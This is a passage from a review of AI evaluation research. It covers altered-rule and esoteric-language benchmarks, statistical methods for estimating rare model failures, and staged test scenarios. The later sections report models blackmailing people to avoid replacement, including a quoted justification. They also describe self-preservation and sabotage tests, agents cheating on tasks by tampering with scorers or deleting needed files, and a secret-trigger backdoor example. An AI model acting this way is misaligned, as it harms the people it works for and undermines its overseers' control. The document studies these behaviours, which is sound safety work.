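Testers can also change a rule in a task that models know well. McCoy and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues in which models had to work out the result of Python code. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, but in the altered version the models had to assume that numbering started at 1. With the list 7, 8, 9, item 1 is 8 under the real rule and 7 under the altered one. The models reliably did worse on the altered versions across a range of such tasks.

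Counting from 1 is no harder than counting from 0, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The prompt's wording is harder to rule out as a cause. It contradicts nearly everything the model has read about Python, and the model may apply the usual rule or treat the new one as a mistake. A tester could check this by presenting the altered rule as part of an invented language, without mentioning Python. If accuracy recovered, the conflict with Python would be the cause.

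A milder change is to keep the rules and write new questions of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* cites a comparison between GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a similar set that can't have been in the models' training data. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new set. If the two sets are equally difficult, the gap shows how much training on the old questions or close copies raised those models' scores.

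Later tests have used much broader changed premises. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%. But the test has no matching questions about the real world. Explaining the actual effects of smartphones might be just as hard, so the score doesn't show how much difficulty the changed premise added. GPT-5.4, which has the same developer as GPT-5.5, did all the grading.

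### Programming languages that few people use

The largest gap between a familiar and an unfamiliar version of the same problem comes from *EsoLang-Bench*. It consists of 80 programming problems to solve in five languages that people invented as jokes or challenges:

- **Brainfuck** has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values.
- **Befunge-98** lays out a program on a grid, and execution can run in four directions.
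- **Whitespace** uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** has no variables and builds everything from a few basic functions.
- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays, and the dialogue performs the calculations.

All five languages can express any program that Python can. But Python has 340 to over 60,000 times as many public repositories as any of them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

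The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. They worked from documentation alone, with three solved examples, or in one of three set-ups that let them revise a program up to five times after software had run it. In the simplest, the model saw the test results and errors. The second added another copy of the model as a critic, and the third split the work between a planner, a coder and a critic. These are the best scores any of the models achieved:

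| Language | Public repositories | Documentation only | Solved examples | Test results | Results and critic | Planner, coder and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

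In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. In the unusual languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest of four levels, such as adding two numbers. The next level includes tasks such as computing a factorial. The best score, 11.2% of the 80 problems, came from solving nine of the 20 easy ones in Befunge-98. Giving the models solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

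The Python results show that the models knew how to solve the problems, but rarity may not have caused the failures, because the languages are also difficult by design. Adding two numbers takes one symbol in Python, but in Brainfuck it takes a loop that moves a value from one memory cell to another, one unit at a time.

The benchmark's developers argue that difficulty alone can't explain the collapse, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and found new mathematical results. That comparison is weak because a system can be good at mathematics but bad at the careful bookkeeping needed to write a long program without variable names. Their comparison with Rust is better. Models do well in Rust even though it is less common than Python, but it wasn't designed to be awkward.

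Models don't consistently score higher in languages with more repositories. They score zero in Whitespace, which has more repositories than Befunge-98, and they score higher in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has far more. The rank correlation between the best score in each language and its number of repositories is only 0.1, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Five languages are too few to prove much, but a language's design clearly matters.

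The errors suggest at least two obstacles. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs, but many gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. In Whitespace, models kept producing visible characters even when explicitly told not to. They could have produced the right characters, because their tokenizers have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks.

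Examples help more when a rare language resembles a common one. In another study that *EsoLang-Bench* cites, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, which derives from Python. *EsoLang-Bench* concedes that it can't prove rarity is the cause. It proposes an experiment that could, in which researchers would invent a small language, hold the complexity of its syntax constant and vary how much of it a model sees in training. The MicroPy experiments did something similar on a small scale by leaving one kind of function out of the training data.

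### When a new kind of puzzle becomes familiar

A test of unfamiliar tasks works only while the tasks stay unfamiliar. *EsoLang-Bench* relies on its languages having no commercial value, which gives model developers little reason to train on them. But a benchmark gives them a reason once it becomes well known. *EsoLang-Bench* acknowledges that its resistance to training weakens over time, and describes a plan to add at least 40 private problems every six months.

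In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to discover. This was almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8%. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review with figures up to August 10, 2026, compares this score with press reports of results on Witness, a separate set of puzzles of the same general kind, where Opus 5 scored 43.4 and was statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. In one puzzle environment, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move.

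Kaliaperumal takes this as a sign that Opus 5 had trained on similar puzzles. Stating the rules before trying anything is good evidence of familiarity with that environment. The tie is weaker evidence, because the two tests may require different skills, and a small test can't detect a small lead. It would be better to compare how much Opus 5 improved on each test over the previous Opus model. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 and almost none on Witness would point to narrow training, while similar gains on both would suggest a more general improvement.

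Training a model on a type of puzzle is legitimate and may be the best way to make it good at such puzzles. But as with HateCheck, testers then need new material to see how the model handles something unfamiliar, and once they publish that material, developers can train on it too.

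## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A targeted test can show that a model fails on some kind of input, but not how often that kind of input comes up. Testers can calculate that frequency for carry cascades from the rules of arithmetic, but for most failures they have to estimate it by sampling.

### How many trials it takes

The simplest method is to draw inputs at random from the reference distribution, run the model on them and count the failures. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

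(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is at most about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 10,000 trials, the bound is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 failures in a million uses.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than bounding it. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 trials. For a standard error ε of a tenth of that rate, the tester needs about p/ε² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10 million trials. In general, the relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed, so a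 relative error of a tenth requires about 100 failures, however rare they are.

| Failure rate | Trials without a failure needed to rule out a higher rate | Trials needed to measure the rate to within a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

Accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the first means 1,000 failures in a million uses and the second means 10. A benchmark with 1,000 questions can't reliably distinguish two such models, because the less accurate one has a 37% chance of a perfect score (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

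### Random inputs and random outputs

A model's failures can vary for two reasons. Users send different prompts, and the model can give different answers to the same prompt. The overall failure rate combines both:

rate = Σ P(x) · e(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of prompt x under the reference distribution. The other factor, e(x), is the elicitation probability, which is how likely x is to produce the failure when the model is sampled repeatedly.

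Two models with the same overall failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose both fail in 1 of every 10,000 runs, but the first fails at that rate on every prompt, while the second always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. A user who sees a failure can nearly always get a good answer from the first model by repeating the prompt, but this never works with the second. If a tester ran a single prompt a million times, the first model would fail about 100 times. The second would almost certainly not fail at all, so the tester would learn nothing about the prompts on which it does.

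Researchers have developed separate methods for the two kinds of randomness. Some methods vary the prompt, and others look for rare answers to a fixed prompt. Most build on importance sampling.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution that the tester actually uses. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

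rate = Σ P(x) · e(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · e(x)

The second sum is an average over draws from Q, with each failure weighted by P(x)/Q(x). An input that Q produces ten times as often as P does gets a weight of one tenth. The result is correct on average as long as Q can produce every input on which the model can fail.

Suppose a word problem contains a number with 100 equally likely values. One value makes the model fail 1% of the time, and the others never cause a failure. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 ordinary draws, a tester would expect one failure but have a 37% chance of seeing none.

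Now suppose the tester uses a sampler that picks the troublesome value half the time. In 10,000 draws, this value comes up about 5,000 times and causes about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is:

50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001

This is the right answer, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need 500,000 draws to be as precise.

The sampler can also produce a misleading estimate. Suppose a second value, unknown to the tester, also makes the model fail 1% of the time, so the true rate is now 2 in 10,000. If the sampler divides the other half of its draws equally among the remaining 99 values, the second value comes up only about 50 times. In about 60% of such experiments it causes no failures, and the tester reports roughly half the true rate. In the others, each failure it causes has a weight of 1.98 and counts as much as 99 failures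 from the first value. The average over many experiments is still correct, but a single experiment will usually give too low an estimate, and the tester can't detect this from the data.

### Finding the troublesome values automatically

In the example, the tester knew in advance which value caused trouble. Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s, to find such values automatically.

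The study used nine templates for school mathematics problems. It built on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark on which models had lost accuracy when the details of familiar problems changed. Varying the names and numbers in a template gives about 100,000 problems. In one problem made from a template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The model has to calculate the number of blue golf balls.

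The reference distribution P makes every version of a problem equally likely. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with a sampler Q that is the same as P.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model on them and collect the failures. If there are none, draw another batch.
3. For each parameter, such as the fraction of blue balls, calculate what share of the failures has each value. Weight each failure by P/Q, so that values don't look worse merely because Q already favours them.
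4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards these shares: new Q = 0.1 × share + 0.9 × old Q.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix some of P back into Q, between 10% and 50%. With 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10.
7. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from this mixture.

The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur under P. Building it directly would require already knowing all the failures, so the cross-entropy method searches for the closest approximation among samplers that choose each parameter independently.

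The method saves work only if failures cluster, and for the three small models in the study they often did:

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | Blue golf balls | Fraction of 2/7 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sugar and water for coffee | One cup of water in the ratio | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit | Area of 35 | 81% |

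Some of these are arithmetic errors. gpt-oss-20b calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24, and Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. In the coffee problem, Qwen converted cups into teaspoons, although the problem only required a ratio. But the problem gives a combined total of "teaspoons of sugar and cups of water", which is an odd sum, so its wording may have contributed to the error.

The failures cluster partly because Kim and colleagues scored a majority vote over several answers, which removes most occasional errors and leaves the problems that the model nearly always gets wrong. For example, if a vote takes three answers and at least two must be right, a problem that the model gets wrong 10% of the time fails in 2.8% of votes, while one that it gets wrong 90% of the time fails in 97.2%.

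The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate, with the largest gain for Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, there was almost no gain on the same problem. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to study, the median gain was about 4.6 times at the largest number of votes and 10% mixing. The method helps little when failures are spread widely.

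To check the estimates, Kim and colleagues had already generated 16 to 40 answers to every version of every problem. The savings would matter only for problems with too many versions to run in full.

The estimates also showed differences between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On one template, with 16 answers per vote, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b, but both would most likely get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 such problems.

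### Reaching a rare event in stages

The cross-entropy method can't start until the model has failed at least once. If a failure has degrees of severity, a tester can instead approach it in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RareTrap. The paper studies answers of 20,000 tokens or more and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which waste computing power.

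RareTrap breaks a rare event into a chain of nested events, each of which is fairly common given the one before. If F₁ is an answer above some moderate length, F₂ a longer one and so on up to the target Fₘ, then:

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort shows how this works:

1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
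2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those answers and made 900 more by repeatedly changing them slightly. If a changed prompt produced an answer below 878 tokens, they rejected it and kept the previous prompt.
3. Of the answers in this new group, the longest 10% had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the procedure raised the threshold to 8,118.
4. In the last group, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

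The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one over-long answer in that many runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its over-long answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text.

Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In each case, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events, which they couldn't check this way.

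These percentages depend heavily on where the prompts come from. To make the distribution reproducible, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model, called the surrogate. The formula does not enforce grammar, so most of the prompts are jumbles that few users would send. A provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

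The estimated failure rate depends on the surrogate, because changing the surrogate changes the distribution. For instance, Nemotron Nano 9B produced over-long answers to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to only 0.9% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

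The figures can still help compare models that receive the same prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the rate of over-long answers from ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. But the size of the difference between models depends on the prompts. Qwen3.8-27B produced over-long answers 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning with one surrogate and 13 times as often with another.

### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

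Importance sampling and staged sampling both require the tester to find actual failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked whether a tester could estimate a failure rate without finding any failures.

ARC illustrates the idea with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is practically impossible. But someone who understands how the function works can estimate the probability of that string as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ without searching, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

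Wu and Hilton set up a much simpler problem for language models, which was to estimate how often a random input would make the model output one particular token. They used Transformers with one, two and four layers and always took the most likely next token. They tested eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled Spanish, and "He screamed:" followed by fragments in capital letters. In every case, a program drew the tokens independently of one another.

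"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to get reference values for how often it outputs a given token. It then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

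Two of their methods use importance sampling. They measure how changing each input token would affect the target token's score, and favour the changes that raise it. Two others, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, use the vectors inside the model instead. The better of these works like this:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the final vector for each, just before the model turns it into token scores.
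2. Split every vector into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other across the inputs.
3. Combine the first part of each vector with the second part of every other one. With 65,536 vectors, this would give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
4. Calculate what share of the artificial vectors would make the target token come out.

An efficient algorithm can do the last step without building all the combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, not just uncorrelated.

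Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by this method. The simpler form of extrapolation was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because it might work where search has no realistic chance of finding a failure. Training a model to lower the extrapolated estimate could also be a new way to make failures rarer. Training it to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do.

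#### A different way of scoring the estimates

A later study changed this picture. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate q against the reference value p with this formula:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula they had fitted to the reference values.

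Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has reference values in practice, since the true rate is what the method is meant to find. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They then ran the same test without adjusting the estimates.

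For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable input and so estimated zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that applies the staged approach to the model's final vectors. At each stage, it raises the minimum score the target token must reach relative to its strongest competitor. Its estimates were less biased than extrapolation's, but individual estimates were often further off.

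The best method depended on the relative weight given to overestimates and underestimates. When they counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better than the new method because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone screening for a catastrophic failure might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while someone dividing an inspection budget might not.

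Even the reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a standard error of nearly 50%. A weakness of the new method is that it may reach a vector that does not correspond to any possible text.

These results are far from practical safety testing. The models are tiny, the inputs are jumbled text, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. ARC suggests that the same framework could cover more realistic events if another language model judged the output, for example by deciding whether a piece of code contains a bug.

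### Rare answers to a single prompt

Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the model's answers. They have an advantage over testers who vary the prompt, because the model defines the reference distribution. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely a given answer is.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed their method from statistical physics. They studied a model with 8 million weights, trained on TinyStories, and asked how often it would continue a children's story in language that is very hard to read. A standard readability formula, based on the length of words and sentences, gave every continuation x a score φ(x). They then sampled from a tilted version of the model's distribution:

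p_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) · p(x)

A negative λ makes hard-to-read continuations more likely, and a more negative λ strengthens the effect. Because this tilted distribution can't be sampled directly, a program cuts the current continuation at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change using a rule that produces the tilted distribution in the long run. The researchers repeated this with increasingly strong tilts, then reweighted all the samples to recover the original probabilities.

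Dorman and colleagues could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, using about as many tokens. But doubling the number of steps changed some of the smallest estimates considerably, so they trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates.

The method also produced examples of the rare texts. In one, a character named "Trurururu" appears, and then the syllable "ru" repeats more than 50 times. The model gave some of these texts a fairly high probability, although its training data contained nothing like them. This fits LeBrun and colleagues' finding that models overestimate the probability of garbled text.

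#### Building a model that fails more often

A tester can also build a second model that fails more often than the original, sample from it and reweight the answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the unsafe model by activation steering, which shifts the original model's internal vectors in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report that this method cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful answers with probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They point out that the method needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to get if the behaviour is very rare.

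Their own method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's weights. Training pushes the copy towards the rare event and penalises it for moving too far from the original. The penalty matters because the weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens:

w(y) = Π p(yᵢ | earlier tokens) / q(yᵢ | earlier tokens)

p is the original model and q is the altered copy. If the probabilities they give each token differ by 10%, always in the same direction, the weight of a 100-token answer differs from 1 by a factor of nearly 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰). A few answers can then dominate the estimate.

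The copy can also learn only one way of failing, like the sampler that missed the second troublesome value. Yang and colleagues warn that a sample's weights can look stable even when it misses a whole group of failures.

The tests covered GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion weights, using more than 300 events with known reference probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and were rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

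#### Copying the promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model without building a second one. The model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals so that the method can make more copies of the partial answers that look likely to end in failure.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look more likely than the rest to end in failure. The program replaces those 10 with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. It reduces the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. The model then continues all 1,000. If 25 of the 500 copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005.

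The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers, but a poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tried several groupings on a story prompt that led to toxic text about once in 80,000 runs. The best one used the model's internal vectors early on and a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. With the toxicity score alone, the method was 0.38 times as efficient, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show how it will develop. With random groups, it was 0.18 times as efficient and usually gave an estimate of zero.

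If a method uses only the original model, its samples remain useful when the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that about seven times as many stories counted as toxic, their estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from two methods that had tuned their sampling to the old threshold were off by about 60%.

### What every estimate depends on

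All these methods need a reference distribution, and the estimated failure rate means little without it. For a fixed prompt, the distribution depends on the prompt and on sampling settings such as temperature, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 for one prompt can't be used to infer the rate for another. For varied prompts, the tester has to choose the mix of prompts, and RareTrap shows how much that choice can matter.

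These methods also need a reliable scorer to decide which outputs are failures. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 runs and the scorer wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. The measured rate will be about 11 in 100,000, and ten out of every eleven apparent failures will be false alarms. More samples will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it. Searching for failures can increase the error by steering the sampler towards inputs that confuse the scorer. The cross-entropy method, for example, would favour questions with wrong answer keys as readily as questions that expose a real weakness. Mathematics templates largely avoid this problem because a program can calculate the answers, but judging whether a reply is harmful is much harder.

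Finally, any method that beats direct sampling needs some measure of how close an input or partial answer is to failure. Eshra and colleagues used the answer's length, and Wu and Hilton used the target token's score. Many serious failures have no obvious measure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting important data, which either happens or doesn't. They suggest guiding the search with a related signal, such as whether the agent issues any delete command, but still counting failures by the strict definition.

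Without a useful signal to guide it toward failures, a search may find none even though they exist. The 3/n bound doesn't apply then, because it assumes that the trials came from the reference distribution. For example, a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains one secret phrase could pass a long search if prompts containing most of the phrase scored as harmless as any others.

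## Staged high-stakes scenarios

When testers have no signal to guide a search for rare failures, they can build the dangerous situation themselves. A company's email agent might work for years before it reads a message about its own replacement, but a tester can write that message in a minute and run the scenario a hundred times.

### The parts of a scenario

Two examples of staged scenarios come from the AI developer Anthropic and the AI safety company Gray Swan. Anthropic's is a blackmail scene, which Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes from the company's documentation for its Claude 4 models. Faisal (2026) describes Gray Swan's scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

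| Part | Blackmail scene | Storage scene |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Email agent at a fictional company | Agent that maintains a shared store of build files |
| Goal | Serve the company's stated aim | Free up space |
| Pressure | Emails imply that another system will soon replace the agent | Another team still needs a file of 9,100 MB |
| Available actions | Send emails, including a threat to reveal an affair, or accept the replacement | Delete files, report a problem |
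| What the scorer checks | Whether the agent made the threat | Whether the agent deleted the file |

These scenes test whether a model will do something it is able to do, such as write a threatening email. Each scene therefore needs at least one acceptable action that the model can take, and the model must have the facts that make the other action wrong. In the storage scene, the agent knowingly chooses the wrong action only if it deletes the file after seeing the warning that another team needs it. If it hasn't seen the warning, the deletion is a mistake, which is a matter of capability or care.

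Scoring a scenario can be as hard as writing it. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that agents could easily cheat on and compared ways of detecting the cheating. A language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests of the finished program helped only a little. Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* instead plants specific ways to cheat in each task, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. However, this automatic check covers only the planted cheats.

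### Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment study

The best-known staged scenarios come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues, which put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies. According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), each model received a harmless business goal, access to invented sensitive information, and tools for sending emails or acting in the simulated environment. The goal could be as vague as serving American interests. The researchers then made the goal conflict with the company's new direction, threatened to replace the model, or did both.

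Every model behaved harmfully in at least some scenarios. In the main blackmail comparison, with 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement could produce harmful behaviour on its own. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

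*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical piece of reasoning from the test. The model acknowledges that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", argues that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to serve American interests, and goes ahead. This is evidence that the model understood what it was doing, although written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to an action.

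### Bloom: generating scenes for a named behaviour

Lynch and colleagues wrote their scenes by hand, which limited them to a small number. Bloom, an open-source tool from Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, has language models do most of the work. The user describes a behaviour and can add example transcripts. Bloom then goes through four stages:

1. A model studies the description and explains what the behaviour is and how it might come about.
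2. It invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and a set of instructions for the model under test.
3. It acts out every scenario, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. The scene runs until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour was present.

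The average score measures severity. The main measure of frequency, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. It differs from the elicitation probability of a fixed prompt because both the scenes and the conversations within them vary.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination:

| Behaviour | What happens in the scene | Length |
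|---|---|---|
| Delusional sycophancy | A user expresses fantastical beliefs, such as being able to talk to a pet by telepathy | 5 turns |
| Self-preservation | The model faces shutdown or replacement | 5 turns |
| Self-preferential bias | The model judges several options, one of which is tied to itself | 1 turn |
| Instructed sabotage | The model has an ordinary task and an order to carry out a harmful one covertly | 15 turns |

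Unlike the others, the sabotage scenes measure the model's ability to do harm and its willingness to obey, because the instructions tell it to do harm. They don't show whether it would sabotage anything on its own. Averaging the four rates into one "misalignment score" would combine measures of different things.

Nobody knows the true frequency of such behaviours, so the researchers checked Bloom on models with known quirks. They gave a model secret instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the model showed about as often without the instructions.

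The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Scores from Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in the main tests, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. This figure may slightly overstate the model's reliability as a judge, because the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying the mistakes of similar models.

The rates depend heavily on the model that runs the scenes. For the quirk of growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, the quirky and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 ran the scenes, and by about six when other models ran them. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed how four Claude models ranked for self-preference. The rankings agreed only weakly (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), though Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. The researchers advise always quoting a Bloom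 result with the configuration that produced it.

Some scenes brought out the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never. Scenes in between gave very different scores when repeated, so a single run shows little about them. The average over a set of 100 scenes can still be fairly stable.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Blackmail is an exotic failure, but an agent can have a chance to cheat in the middle of routine work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for this called Reward Hacking. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as in the storage scene. These are some of the results:

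| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but the differences near the top are less certain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

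A score of 4% is an average failure rate, so it could come from one scenario in which the model always cheats or from occasional cheating in all 25. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps readers tell the two apart.

The company keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

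### Are the scenes too contrived?

Critics can fairly object that the blackmail scene reads like a thriller. The agent happens to learn from the same inbox that it will be replaced and that the person responsible has a compromising secret. The model may simply be continuing the story the way such stories usually go.

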